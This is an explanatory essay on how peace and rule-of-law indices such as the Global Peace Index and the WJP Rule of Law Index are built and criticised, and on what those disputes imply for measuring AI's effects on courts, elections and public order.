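# What contested peace and rule-of-law indices teach about measuring AI's effects on society

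## What these indices are and why AI researchers look to them

A composite index uses a formula to combine several indicators into a single score. An indicator is one measured quantity or judgement, such as the homicide rate, that stands for part of a larger concept. Research institutes, lobby groups and international bodies publish composite indices of human development, corruption, economic freedom and much else, usually as a yearly ranking of countries. Two of the best known cover peace and the rule of law. Both have been published for well over a decade and steadily criticised throughout, which makes them useful to people now trying to measure how artificial intelligence affects courts, elections and public order.

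Saisana and Tarantola (2002), who reviewed the composites then in use, defined a composite as a mathematical combination of a set of indicators. They acknowledged that the choice of indicators often trades some scientific accuracy for data that makers can afford to collect. The usual reason for combining indicators, according to Mazziotta (2024) of Italy's national statistics institute, is that some concepts have several dimensions that no single indicator captures, and the human eye cannot take in more than three dimensions at once. Anyone comparing 150 countries on twenty indicators has to drop some or merge them.

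### Five steps and a toy example

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, wrote the standard manual, *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), with the European Commission's research centre. It sets out ten steps, as does the Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards*. For most purposes, these can be reduced to five: defining what to measure, gathering data, scoring it, combining the scores and publishing the result.

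Suppose someone wants to build an index of public safety for three invented countries. Defining the concept means deciding what "safety" covers, and the maker chooses two parts, being safe and feeling safe. According to the Commission's guide, this step and the choice of indicators may take two thirds of the project's time. Gathering the data means finding a number for each part in each country. The maker uses homicides per 100,000 people for being safe and, for feeling safe, the share of people who tell a pollster that they do not feel safe walking alone at night.

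The two numbers come in different units, so nobody can add them up yet. Scoring puts them on a common scale. The usual method is min-max normalisation, which rescales each indicator by its lowest and highest values:

score = (value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

More homicide and more fear both mean less safety, so the maker subtracts each result from 1, which makes 1 the best score and 0 the worst. The maker then chooses weights (each indicator's share of the total score) and takes the weighted average. With equal weights, the result looks like this.

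| Country | Homicides per 100,000 | Feel unsafe at night | Homicide score | Fear score | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| B | 6 | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| C | 11 | 60% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

B ranks first, although its homicide rate is six times that of A, because its good score on fear offsets its middling score on homicide. Specialists call this property of averages compensation. The order also depends on the weights, and A overtakes B once homicide carries more than 60 per cent of the total. The scores are also relative to the countries included. If C is removed from the table, A and B mark the two ends of each scale and tie at 0.5, though nothing in either country has changed.

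Before publishing, a careful maker checks how much such choices change the ranking, and the Commission's guide recommends printing ranks and scores with confidence intervals. It also tells makers that "it is your role to find stories in the numbers". Both pieces of advice are sensible, but printing the intervals makes it harder to tell a story about a country's rise or fall.

### Peace, the rule of law and SDG 16

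The Global Peace Index (GPI) comes from the Institute for Economics & Peace, a think tank based in Sydney. Steve Killelea, an Australian technology entrepreneur and philanthropist, founded the index, and a panel of experts helped choose its indicators and set their weights in 2007. The Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Peace Index 2026* (2026) is the twentieth edition. It ranks 163 countries and territories, home to 99.7 per cent of the world's population, on 23 indicators. Six cover ongoing conflict, such as deaths in civil wars. Eleven cover safety and security, including both indicators from the toy example. The other six cover militarisation, such as military spending as a share of national income. Each indicator is scored from 1 to 5, and lower scores mean more peaceful. Most of the data comes from outside the institute, from conflict researchers at Uppsala University, UN agencies,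 the polling firm Gallup and analysts at the Economist Intelligence Unit. In 2026 Iceland ranked first for the nineteenth year in a row and Russia ranked last.

The World Justice Project (WJP), a nonpartisan organisation founded by the late William Neukom, publishes the WJP Rule of Law Index. The *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025* (2025) scores 143 countries and jurisdictions from 0 to 1, where 1 means the strongest rule of law. The score covers eight factors, including constraints on government powers, absence of corruption, and civil and criminal justice, which are divided into 44 sub-factors. Unlike the GPI, the index relies mainly on data that its publisher collects itself. The 2025 edition drew on surveys of more than 215,000 members of the public and over 4,100 questionnaires completed by legal practitioners and scholars. Denmark ranked first and Venezuela last. The 2026 edition came out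 on 21 October and again covers 143 countries, according to LawFuel's *New Zealand Slips in Global Rule of Law Rankings* (2026).

Funding affects which countries the World Justice Project includes in its index. The index began with six countries in 2008, and the organisation says that some of its grants pay for including particular countries. In recent years, such grants alone have determined where the index expanded. The organisation also states that donors have no influence on the scores.

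Both organizations that produce these indices also advocate for what they measure. According to *About the Global Peace Index*, the Institute for Economics & Peace wants to shift the world's focus to peace as an achievable measure of progress. The World Justice Project exists to advance the rule of law. Both hope to change what governments do, so they have a reason to want their rankings noticed, though this is not evidence that any score is biased.

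Sustainable Development Goal 16 (SDG 16), by contrast, is tracked with a set of separate indicators, which the Commission's guide calls a scoreboard and other writers call a dashboard. It is one of seventeen goals for the year 2030 that the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015, and it calls for peaceful societies, access to justice and effective institutions. It has 12 targets, one of which is to reduce all forms of violence significantly. Member states agreed on 24 official indicators to track these targets. The homicide rate is among them too, as is the share of prisoners whom no court has yet sentenced. No official formula combines the 24 indicators, so SDG 16 has no official score or league table.

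According to that guide, defining the concept, choosing indicators and presenting the results are steps for both scoreboards and composites, while scaling, weighting, combining and analysing uncertainty apply only to composites. A scoreboard therefore avoids disputes about weights, but it leaves the reader with two dozen numbers that may conflict. In a later publication that includes its own composites, the OECD repeated the handbook tradition's view that one composite is much easier to interpret than a common trend across many separate indicators. It added that users easily and often misinterpret composites because they cannot see how the makers arrived at them.

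### Who uses the numbers

The World Justice Project's *Global Rule of Law Recession Accelerates as Authoritarian Trend Deepens* (2025), the press release for that year's index, lists governments, multilateral organisations, businesses, academia, the media and civil society as users. Elsewhere the organisation says the index is used to encourage policy reforms, guide the design of programmes, and inform risk assessments and investment decisions. A publisher's own list of its users is weak evidence of how much the numbers influence any given decision, although people certainly cite them.

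Journalists mostly cite the rank. The Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus moves up a place to 30th in world rule of law* (2025) leads with the rank, though it gives a score of 0.67, the same as the year before. In November 2026, LawFuel, a legal news site, led with New Zealand's drop from fifth to seventh, though it also pointed to weaker results on open government and fundamental rights. New Zealand's score was 0.83, the same to two decimal places as in 2025, when Germany and Luxembourg ranked right behind it, also with 0.83.

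Professional bodies use the indices as a starting point. The International Bar Association's *The rule of law backsliding survey report* (2026) opens with the World Justice Project's finding that the rule of law declined in 68 per cent of countries, then reports its own survey, which drew 326 responses. Business groups have built rival measures. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Rule of Law and Business Dashboard 2026* (2026) covers 149 markets and aims, by its own account, to raise issues of corporate concern and make the business case for good governance. People can reasonably want a rule-of-law index to measure different things depending on their situation, as a foreign investor and a prisoner awaiting trial might.

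Some donors pay for an index, and the same or other donors consult it when deciding what to fund. Researchers use the scores in statistical studies, and so do the index makers. For example, the 2025 rule-of-law report includes a chart of its own scores against those of the Global Peace Index.

### What people want to know about AI

These indices already cover much of what people ask about AI's effects on society. The World Justice Project has a sub-factor for unreasonable delay in civil justice, which bears on whether automated tools speed up the courts or slow them down. Another sub-factor covers the integrity of the electoral process, which fabricated videos and automated persuasion might damage. A third covers delay in administrative proceedings, which is relevant to the use of AI in public offices, and the household survey includes questions about trust in institutions. The GPI scores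 violent demonstrations and political instability. An AI impact measure is any index, benchmark or set of indicators that tracks AI's effects on institutions, justice or social stability. Someone building one would find many of the relevant outcomes already listed in these indices.

A capability test, or benchmark, counts how many of a fixed group of tasks an AI model gets right, so it can't substitute for measuring the model's effects on society. The effect on a court, for example, also depends on whether lawyers and judges use the model, what they use it for, who checks the output, and how everyone else adjusts. A model that drafts legal claims flawlessly could help judges get through cases faster because the papers are in better order, or it could lengthen the queue by making suing so cheap that the number of claims doubles. And a mediocre model that millions of people use during an election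 campaign may have more effect than a brilliant one that hardly anybody can access.

Most existing AI indexes leave a gap in measuring AI's effects on society. Puerta Pereira's *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* examines nine of them and finds two main kinds, with three indexes that fit both. One kind tracks development and adoption through measures such as research output, skills and digital infrastructure. The other assesses whether a country has the right laws and policies to govern AI. Researchers at Stanford University originally proposed tracking three dimensions: the volume of AI activity, technical progress and societal impact. Societal impact has proved much harder to measure than the other two. A country could score well on investment and legislation while nobody knew whether its courts had got better or worse.

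The older indices appeal to AI researchers because they measure social outcomes across many countries, year after year. But a peace index only describes the state of a country, while researchers measuring AI's impact must also show that AI caused the outcomes they observe.

The 2026 Global Peace Index (GPI) has 23 indicators, and none of them separates deaths or riots in which AI had a role from those in which it had none. For example, its score for political instability in the United States worsened by 38.5 per cent in a year. Analysts score that indicator by answering five questions on topics such as the risk of social unrest and the concentration of power in the executive, none of which covers the part technology played. The report also has a chapter on AI and conflict, which notes that recorded drone strikes rose 115-fold between 2018 and 2025, but that chapter is separate from the ranking.

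This is not a defect in the GPI. A war makes a country less peaceful whatever caused it, and the index can record that without identifying the cause. Problems arise only when readers treat the description as an explanation. The World Justice Project's 2025 report shows that countries score higher on the rule of law when they are richer and more peaceful and their people live longer. The pages are headed "Benefits of Effective Rule of Law", but the charts establish only a correlation, and the Commission's guide advises, "Don't assume causality from correlation." Richer countries may score higher partly because they can afford better courts.

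Measuring AI's effects on society means addressing causation from the start. If civil cases in some country take longer in 2027 than they did in 2024, the reason might be a surge in machine-written claims, a budget cut, a strike, or a new law that gave more people the right to sue. Working out how much of the delay to attribute to AI requires an estimate of how long cases would have taken without it. The makers of peace and rule-of-law indices can publish a ranking without such an estimate, and none of the five steps produces one.

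## Deciding what counts as peace or the rule of law

Defining the concept, the first of the five steps, determines much of a ranking before anyone collects data. A country might have few murders, a large police force, full prisons and a thriving arms industry. It is peaceful if peace means that residents are safe from violence, less peaceful if peace also requires the state to keep order without much force, and less peaceful still if the weapons it sells abroad count against it. More data would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about what peace means.

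### Negative and positive peace

The Institute for Economics & Peace distinguishes negative peace, the absence of violence or the fear of violence, from positive peace, the attitudes, institutions and structures that create and sustain peaceful societies. The GPI is meant to measure only negative peace, and *Exploring the 23 Indicators of Peace*, a page on the institute's Vision of Humanity website, presents all 23 indicators as signs of it. In *How to Measure Peace*, on the same website, the institute's founder, Steve Killelea, argues that a robust definition has to come first. He points out that anyone who sets out to measure "good government" has created "a myriad of problems" around the word "good".

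Most of the indicators fit the definition well enough. War deaths and murders are violence, and perceptions of crime come close to fear. The numbers of police officers and prisoners per 100,000 people fit less well. They measure neither violence nor fear of it, but a country's score gets worse as either number rises.

A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2012) gives the example of a government that hires more police in response to a wave of murders. The police arrest the killers, the murder rate falls and the prisons fill up. Most citizens would consider this entirely good, but in the index the larger police force and prison population cancel at least part of the gain. The post makes the same point about armies. Military spending sometimes prevents a war, because rival states are less likely to attack a country they cannot easily beat, but the index counts the spending as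 a loss of peace even when it prevents a war.

According to the post, the documentation at the time said that the index was meant to measure both kinds of peace. The post's author wanted a separate index for each. The institute has since moved in that direction on paper by reserving the GPI for negative peace. But its indicators still included police and prisoners when the anti-war campaigner David Swanson reviewed them ten years later.

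There is a case for keeping police and military indicators in a peace index. The Institute for Economics & Peace includes military and internal security spending in its estimate of what violence costs the world economy, and this spending makes up 73 per cent of the total. On this view, guards are a sign that people expect violence, so a society that stays calm with few guards is more peaceful than one that needs many. That seems right when comparing two countries with the same murder rate. It works badly for tracking one country over time, because a government that has just reduced murder by hiring police loses points for hiring them.

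The index counts UN peacekeeping contributions towards peace, so a country improves its score by paying them. In 2026 this indicator improved more than any other, and it is the main reason the militarisation part of the index improved slightly over the year. Meanwhile, 97 countries raised military spending as a share of national income and only 44 cut it. Someone who saw only the overall militarisation result would conclude that the world had disarmed a little. The count of soldiers has a similar weakness. The average fell from 638 per 100,000 people in 2008 to 518 in 2026, a drop that the institute links to technological warfare. An army that replaces infantry with drones therefore looks less militarised on this indicator, regardless of its destructive power.

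### Violence committed abroad

The index also counts arms exports, which shows that its makers wanted to measure more than safety within a country's borders. The most political complaint about the index is that they did not go far enough. Swanson (2022), in *What the Global Peace Index Does and Does Not Measure*, argues that it undercounts the violence states commit in other countries. As he understands it, the indicator for deaths in external conflicts covers only a country's own dead, so a massive bombing campaign could register as zero. He says the indicator for political terror leaves out killings and torture that a state carries out abroad. The index does not count foreign military bases, coups or assassinations at all.

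He also objects that the index divides arms exports by population. In an invented example, a country of 300 million people that sells $10 billion of weapons exports about $3.3 million per 100,000 people. A country of 10 million that sells $1 billion exports $10 million per 100,000, so it comes out three times worse even though it sold a tenth as much.

The makers' advisory panel gave internal peace more weight than external peace because it held that internal peace probably leads to less external conflict, or at least goes with it. Swanson finds this odd, and he has a point. A correlation between the two is no reason to give one more weight, and peace abroad may promote peace at home just as well. He thinks the makers could have said more simply that most of what most countries do is domestic, although he adds that this would not hold for the United States. He also notes that Killelea, in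 his book *Peace in the Age of Chaos*, defends some wars as necessary, including the Gulf War. That view gives Killelea, as founder, less reason to want every foreign war to lower a country's score.

The complaint can be overstated. Russia ranked last in 2026 and Israel was in the bottom five, so waging war across a border plainly does not leave a country near the top. The index also registers any country that took some part in an external conflict in the previous five years, and there are now 103 of those, up from 59 in 2008. Most were supporting a government against rebels or terrorists. The United States is a more awkward case. It ranked 134th after a year in which it fought Iran alongside Israel, but the institute puts its decline down mainly to political instability at home. (Many of the conflict indicators stop at the end of 2025, so the 2026 edition captures the later Iran war only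 in part.)

Swanson argues persuasively that the ranking comes closer to showing where a person is least likely to meet violence than which states do the least harm. He still calls the index "a terrific place to start" once the reader separates its factors. This is close to the advice on Duck of Minerva to set components side by side where combining them hides more than it reveals.

### Thin and thick definitions of the rule of law

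Lawyers have a similar dispute over the rule of law. *How to Develop the EU Justice Scoreboard* (Jakab and Kirchmair, 2021) describes it as a list of requirements meant to stop the state from using its power arbitrarily. Thin definitions cover only how law operates. They require clear, stable and general rules, officials who comply with them, and courts that enforce them evenly. Thick definitions add requirements about what the law contains and how the country is governed, above all fundamental rights and checks on those in power. If a statute bars women from owning land, but everyone can read it and honest courts apply it promptly in every case, the country largely satisfies a thin definition and fails a thick one.

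The World Justice Project says it takes the thick approach. Of its eight factors, regulatory enforcement, civil justice and criminal justice are closest to the thin core, though each can contain thick elements. Constraints on government powers, absence of corruption and fundamental rights are additions to that core, and the organisation gives them as examples of what a thin measure would omit. Open government combines a thin requirement, publishing the laws, with a thick one, letting citizens take part in decisions. Order and security is a result that people hope to get from law. It covers crime and civil conflict, as does the GPI, so the two indices correlate partly because they measure some of the same things.

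The choice of factors can change a country's rank a great deal. Suppose a country scores 0.9 on five factors and 0.3 on constraints, corruption and rights. Its average over all eight is 0.675, about the score that put Cyprus 30th in 2025. Without those three factors, the same country would score 0.9 and finish ahead of New Zealand, which came fifth with 0.83.

The World Justice Project answers people with other definitions by saying that it weights all eight factors equally and so favours none. But somebody with a thin definition wants fundamental rights to have no weight at all, so giving them an eighth of the total already assumes a thick one. Jakab and Kirchmair offer a better defence. They do not expect full agreement on so contested an idea, and advise index makers to adopt, with some caution, a mainstream definition that most constitutional lawyers would accept. A thin index would also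 score an efficient dictatorship too highly. But researchers cannot use a thick index to test whether the rule of law leads to better protection of rights, because its score already includes rights.

The World Justice Project's framework has a ninth factor for informal justice, which covers disputes settled outside the state's courts, for instance by village elders. The World Justice Project's *Informal Justice* says the factor would measure whether such justice is timely, effective and impartial, and whether it respects fundamental rights. The organisation collected data in a dozen countries but left the factor out of the scores. It publicly explains that these systems are so complex that they are hard to assess in a way that allows comparison. But where most people take their disputes to an elder, the civil justice score describes courts that few of them use.

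### Whether rival indices measure the same thing

Møller and Skaaning (2011), in *On the limited interchangeability of rule of law measures*, found that the widely used indices they examined were based on different defining attributes and did not correlate highly with each other. The indices also supported different explanations of why some countries have more rule of law than others, so a researcher's conclusion could depend on which index they used. Møller and Skaaning advise scholars to state their own definition first and then check each index against it, rather than choose the one that covers the most countries or years.

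Mila Versteeg and Tom Ginsburg later compared four major indicators in *Measuring the Rule of Law* and got a result that looks like the reverse. They too found that the makers defined and measured the rule of law differently, yet all four indicators correlated highly, three of them at above 0.95 with one another. The indicators also correlated with a widely used measure of corruption. Versteeg and Ginsburg suggest that all four may be measuring something broader, such as impartial administration. In a follow-up, *Measuring the Rule of Law: Pushing Forward*, they call their findings in many ways consistent with earlier work, which is clearly true of the finding that definitions vary.

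The results on correlation are harder to reconcile, though the two studies may have covered different indices or years. A high correlation also leaves more room for disagreement than it seems to. Suppose two indices each cover 143 countries, with scores that follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.95. A country in the middle of one ranking will be, on average, about fourteen places from the middle of the other. Both indices would place Denmark far above Venezuela, but they would differ on most neighbours in the table, and newspapers report rises and falls among neighbours.

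Versteeg and Ginsburg found that the four rule-of-law indicators moved together even though they had distinct definitions. Killelea is confident that the GPI is not a stand-in for something else, such as income per head, because its definition is precise and its indicators are distinct from one another. Versteeg and Ginsburg's result suggests these reasons are not enough, and only a comparison with income data could show whether he is right.

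### Letting communities choose the signs

All of these definitions come from experts. In 2012, the peace and conflict scholars Pamina Firchow and Roger Mac Ginty started the Everyday Peace Indicators project to see what would happen if people living with a conflict chose the indicators. *Measuring Peace from the Bottom Up with the Pasto Indigenous Group* (Levy and Firchow, 2021) describes the procedure. Researchers hold separate focus groups of ten to fifteen residents for men, women and young people, and ask participants what signs they use to judge whether their community is more or less at peace. Participants check the resulting list, and then the wider community meets and each person casts fifteen votes. Researchers turn the signs with the most votes into a survey that they can repeat over the years.

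The answers are unlike anything in the GPI. The University of Manchester's *Working From the Ground Up* reports that in the project's first round of work, in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe, people mentioned dogs barking at night, because barking meant prowlers. Among the Pasto, an Indigenous group in Colombia, one sign was that there is no garbage in the street, and another was that "the police greet people in the community kindly". The GPI counts police officers but has no indicator for how courteous they are.

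This approach makes it hard to compare places. A researcher on the project told the magazine Indigo that barking dogs come up in places as far apart as South Africa and Colombia, but would not be expected to in Muslim countries, where, according to the researcher, people do not keep dogs. In one Pasto community the sign with the most votes was "The pipeline is not bombed", which is an excellent indicator there but useless in a village without a pipeline. Levy and Firchow faced this problem even within one Indigenous group in one country, when they tried to build a single measure for all 32 Pasto reservations from the signs that five of them had produced. They began with 965 indicators, looked for themes that at least three of the five shared, and cut the list to 40, aiming for a final 20. They concede that they lose more detail as they scale up.

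Mac Ginty and Firchow (2016) also observe that governments and aid agencies often can't act on information unless it reaches them in a prescribed format, and warn that the real stories can be lost in translation. *The Politics of Measurement in the Age of Localization* (Firchow and Dixon, 2025) compares community indicators of reconciliation after Colombia's civil war with two national surveys. The government agency responsible for reparations to victims devoted 70 per cent of its measure to rights and to dealing with the past. Afro-Colombian villages in the Cauca region devoted 60 per cent of theirs to culture and social relations, compared with 38 per cent in farming villages in Antioquia. Firchow and Dixon argue that if a national survey found less reconciliation in Cauca than in Antioquia, the likely reason would be that people in Cauca mean something different by the word.

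Firchow helped invent the community method, and she and Dixon sorted all three sets of questions into categories developed for it, so the comparison is not neutral. Their claim that community indicators are naturally broader than expert ones is also only partly true. Antioquia's list was the most varied of all, but Cauca's was the narrowest, narrower than the government's. The finding that people in the two regions define reconciliation differently does not depend on that claim.

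### What a measure of AI's effects has to define

Anyone measuring AI's effect on "institutions" or "stability" faces all of these choices again. If a court adopts software to decide small claims, and the software applies the same rules to everybody and clears the backlog, the court improves by a thin standard. By a thick standard, the result also depends on whether a losing party can get reasons, challenge the decision before a human, and object that the rule itself is unjust. Defining the measure only as "the quality of justice" lets its maker choose between these standards after seeing the data. The maker also has to decide whose harm counts. If a company sells surveillance software to a foreign police force, the effect may belong to the buyer's country, the seller's, or both, as with arms exports.

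An index must also choose between measuring risk and measuring harm that has already happened. The GPI used to include an expert judgement of how likely a terrorist attack was. Killelea says it proved unreliable because rare attacks are hard to predict, and the institute replaced it with a measure of terrorist activity in the preceding year. That suits an annual index, but a similar measure for AI would not count a serious risk until it had caused harm, and many people who worry about AI would want it counted sooner.

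Protest is probably the hardest case. Nepal's score fell by 9.1 per cent in the 2026 GPI, more than any other country's, after the Gen Z protests of September 2025. Transparency International's *Corruption Perceptions Index 2025* describes anti-government protests in many parts of the world as a sign that people are fed up with unaccountable leaders and want reform. The same protest can make a country less peaceful and show that its people want better government. If a government installs cameras with facial recognition and violent demonstrations halve over the next two years, people may have fewer grievances, or they may be afraid of being identified.

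The GPI partly guards against this mistake because its political terror indicator covers state killings, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, so it would normally register a crackdown. But if surveillance kept people at home without any arrests, that indicator would stay the same while the one for demonstrations improved, and the country would rise in the ranking. Anyone building an AI impact measure would need to state beforehand whether an absence of protest counts as stability when people are afraid to protest. They would also need a way to detect that fear, such as a survey question on whether people feel free to protest.

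## Where the evidence comes from: experts, surveys, event counts and language models

Until 2025 the GPI's score for violent crime came from analysts, who judged whether such crime was likely to be a significant problem for government or business over the next two years. The 2026 score comes from a Gallup survey that asks residents whether they have been assaulted or mugged in the past twelve months. The indicator has the same name and the same weight, 5 per cent of the index, but it now records what people remember happening to them instead of what analysts forecast. A country could therefore move in the ranking with no change in crime. The institute changed the source of three indicators between the two editions, and together they make up about 15 per cent of the index.

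### Judgements by analysts and lawyers

In expert coding, specialists assign scores by following written criteria. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU) does this for the GPI, with more than 100 full-time country experts and 650 local contributors, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace. Most analysts follow two or three countries. An analyst enters a score, a regional director compares it with scores for the rest of the region, and a central team compares scores across regions. If a score looks wrong, they discuss it with the analyst and settle on a figure. An outside panel then reviews the results and can reopen any of them.

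This review should catch a score out of line with those of similar countries. It is less likely to catch a mistake that the analyst and reviewers share, because each reviewer starts from the analyst's number and probably follows the same news. It also gives no estimate of error. For that, the EIU would need a second analyst to score the same country without seeing the first score.

A score depends on the questions as much as on the people answering them. One of the five questions behind the political instability score is how likely an opposition party is to come to power and cause a significant deterioration in business conditions. If a party that promises to nationalise the banks looks set to win a fair election, the country scores as less peaceful on this question. Companies deciding where to invest want to know this, but it has little to do with violence or the fear of it.

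The index now depends less on such judgements. In the 2025 edition, the Institute for Economics & Peace took five indicators from EIU analysts, worth 27 per cent of the total. In the 2026 list, two indicators come from them, worth 12 per cent, although the accompanying text gives the number as three. The analysts also estimate missing homicide and police figures, so some indicators that the institute classes as quantitative still rely partly on expert judgement.

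The World Justice Project surveys people who work with the law. According to its *WJP Rule of Law Index 2025 Methodology* (2025), the organisation finds them through directories of law firms, universities and NGOs and through its own network, and its staff vet them. Its four questionnaires cover civil and commercial law, criminal and constitutional law, labour law, and public health. The 4,100 completed questionnaires average about 29 per country, or roughly seven per subject. Some questions ask for a general impression, while others describe an invented case in great detail and ask what would happen. The detail means that a lawyer in Peru and one in Norway are at least judging the same facts.

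Seven people is a small group to judge a country's labour courts, and the organisation acknowledges that its estimates are less precise where it has few experts. The group may also be unrepresentative. The questionnaires come in seven languages, including Thai but not Chinese, Japanese or Indonesian, so a lawyer in Jakarta has to answer in a foreign language. This probably skews the group towards people who deal with foreign clients and see the better-run courts.

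The World Justice Project shows returning experts their answers from the year before to remove noise. A lawyer who ticked "likely" last year and forgot might tick "very likely" this year when nothing has changed, and with seven respondents a few such slips can move a country's score. But the reminder also makes it easy to repeat an old answer while the courts slowly get worse. The World Justice Project could measure this effect by withholding the reminder from a random half of its returning experts and comparing the two groups.

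### Asking residents

The household poll reaches people whom the legal questionnaires miss. It has 127 questions about perceptions and 213 about experience, and local polling companies usually put them to about 1,000 people in each country. Asking whether officials are corrupt produces an opinion, which may reflect last week's scandal more than anything the respondent has seen. Reports of specific events, such as an official demanding a bribe for a permit, are better evidence, but there are fewer of them. If 5 per cent of a sample of 1,000 have been through a civil case, only 50 people can say how it went, and any percentage calculated from their answers has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

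The World Justice Project usually gives poll questions and expert questions equal weight within a sub-factor, so the views of about seven specialists can count as much as those of a thousand residents. This is defensible for a question about appeals procedure, which few residents could answer, but less so for one about whether the police take bribes.

For many years the polls covered only the three largest cities in each country. The organisation now has national samples for 115 of its 143 countries and is replacing the remaining city samples, but it polls each country only every few years. Its data for China come from face-to-face interviews with 508 people in Shanghai, Beijing and Guangzhou in 2018, which leaves out the countryside. People who fear the authorities may also not tell a stranger that the police are corrupt, so repression could improve a country's score even if the sample were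 larger.

The GPI's two Gallup questions, on assault and on walking alone at night, carry less political risk for the person answering. But some victims of violence at home may not think of it as assault when a pollster asks. Where Gallup has no data, the institute uses a statistical method to predict from other data what residents would have answered, and bases the country's score on that prediction.

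### Counting deaths and demonstrations

The GPI's data on wars come mainly from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose researchers record violent events and the deaths in each. The index counts a dispute over government or territory as an armed conflict if fighting between two parties kills at least 25 people in a year. A conflict with 25 to 999 deaths counts as a quarter of a war, and one with 1,000 or more counts as a whole war. The index then adjusts for how many of the past five years the conflict lasted.

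An event count includes only events that somebody reported, and war makes reporting difficult. The institute puts deaths from internal conflict at just over 181,000 worldwide in 2025. In an endnote, it cites estimates from satellite images that as many as 150,000 people died in the Sudanese city of El Fasher alone. A paramilitary force captured the city in October 2025 after an 18-month siege. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the siege began in 2024 and the El Fasher figure may include people who starved. But if the El Fasher figure is even roughly right, the world total is probably far too low.

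Sudan's score for deaths would not change, because any country with 10,000 or more already gets the worst score. Undercounting distorts the results more near the thresholds. If 30 people die in a remote insurgency and journalists hear of only 20, the dataset records no armed conflict there.

The institute measures violent demonstrations with data from the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which sorts events into types. The institute gives each type a weight, from 1 for a protest in which the authorities intervened to 4 for mob violence, and then adds deaths, which count for more than incidents. Excessive force against protesters has a weight of 2, so a mob attack counts twice as much against a country as police using excessive force on a peaceful march, if nobody dies in either. The institute chose the weights, so a score built from event counts still contains a judgement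 about which events are worse.

The Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) describes the choice between these kinds of evidence as a trade-off. Subjective measures are more open to bias, objective ones may miss things that are hard to count, and event data show what happens but are hard to use for comparing countries.

### Whether experts see a decline that is not there

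This trade-off is behind a dispute over whether democracy is declining worldwide, a trend political scientists call backsliding. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates countries on political freedom, finds a decline. So does Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project at the University of Gothenburg with about 4,200 country experts. Both depend heavily on expert judgement.

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding*, Little and Meng (2023) looked instead at facts that take little judgement to record, such as how well incumbents do in elections. If leaders around the world were tilting the system in their own favour, they would probably lose less often. Little and Meng found little evidence of global democratic decline over the preceding decade. They suggested two reasons why expert ratings might differ from these counts. Experts may have become gloomier, perhaps because of what they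 read, or leaders may have moved to subtler methods that the counts miss. They concede that a major decline might be happening in ways that only judgement can detect, but say that existing evidence does not justify claiming that it is.

Freedom House replied in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that the two sides disagree because they use different ranges of indicators. In *Objectivity of Measurement in Political Science* (2025), the philosopher Sharon Crasnow calls Little and Meng's idea of democracy "quasi-minimalist". Elections that change the government are a central example for them, though they also consider limits on executive power, free media and rights.

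A president could fill the constitutional court with loyalists, help friends buy the critical television stations and win re-election with the same 52 per cent as before. A competent expert would lower the country's score. But an expert who had spent five years reading that democracy is dying everywhere might lower the score even if none of this had happened. The published indices would look the same in both cases. Little and Meng showed that democratic decline is hard to find in things that are easy to count, so finding out whether experts are imagining it requires studying the experts.

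Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, tested whether pessimism about the world affects how experts judge their own country. They surveyed 334 V-Dem experts, about a fifth of those who coded in 2024. Some 88 per cent thought that democracy had declined worldwide, and those who were gloomier about the world were also gloomier about their own country. That correlation cannot show which belief caused the other, so the researchers randomised the order of the questions. Half answered a question about global democracy before one about democracy in their own country, and half answered in the opposite order. If worry about the world makes experts judge their own country more harshly, those asked about the world first should rate their own country lower.

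The experts who had first thought about global democracy were only slightly gloomier than the others. They averaged 0.31 against 0.35 on a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial improvement), and a gap of that size could easily be chance. They were clearly gloomier when asked whether restaurants in their country had got better or worse, averaging 0.63 against 0.71. Marquardt and colleagues take this to mean that experts can keep their own subject separate from their general mood.

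They also compared the experts' beliefs with the scores those experts had given for 2012 and 2023. Changes in the scores tracked beliefs about the expert's own country more closely than beliefs about the world. On the questions closest to the idea of liberal democracy, the relationship was 0.16 for beliefs about the country and 0.09 for beliefs about the world.

This is useful evidence against a large bias, but it does not settle the matter. Changing the order of two questions is a very mild treatment compared with a decade of headlines, which every expert in the study had already lived through. The data are compatible with effects ranging from a small positive one to a drop of 0.11. Because the decline that Freedom House reports is gradual, even a small bias would account for some of it if thousands of coders shared that bias. V-Dem has an interest in the answer and published the study in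 its own working paper series, but the researchers registered most of their analyses in advance, which limits their freedom to pick a convenient result.

The same problem would affect any AI impact measure that asks specialists whether AI is harming courts or elections, because they too will have read years of alarming or excited coverage. The measure's designers could randomise the question order from the first survey, which takes almost no effort.

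### Scoring reports about countries

The GPI's political terror indicator, worth 5 per cent of the index, is a step further removed from events. It comes from the Political Terror Scale, an academic project whose researchers and volunteers read the annual human rights reports of Amnesty International and the US State Department and give each country report a score from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The GPI averages the two. (The project also scores reports by Human Rights Watch, but the GPI does not list these among its sources.)

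The Political Terror Scale's *Boundaries, Borders, and Front Lines* explains that "we assign scores to reports and not to countries", although people often read the scores as verdicts on countries. A score of 1 means that the organisation that wrote the report described no abuses, which may be because there were none or because it missed them.

Ukraine shows how far this measure can depart from what residents experience. Between 2023 and 2024, its score fell from 3 to 1 based on Amnesty's report and from 3 to 2 based on the State Department's, which lowered the average from 3 to 1.5 during a war. The coders count only abuses by a state's own agents on territory it controls, and they score the areas under Russian occupation separately, at 5. Ukraine's score therefore reflects how two organisations portrayed the Ukrainian authorities. By itself, the change improves Ukraine's overall GPI score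 by nearly 0.08, and Ukraine was among the countries that improved most in the 2026 edition.

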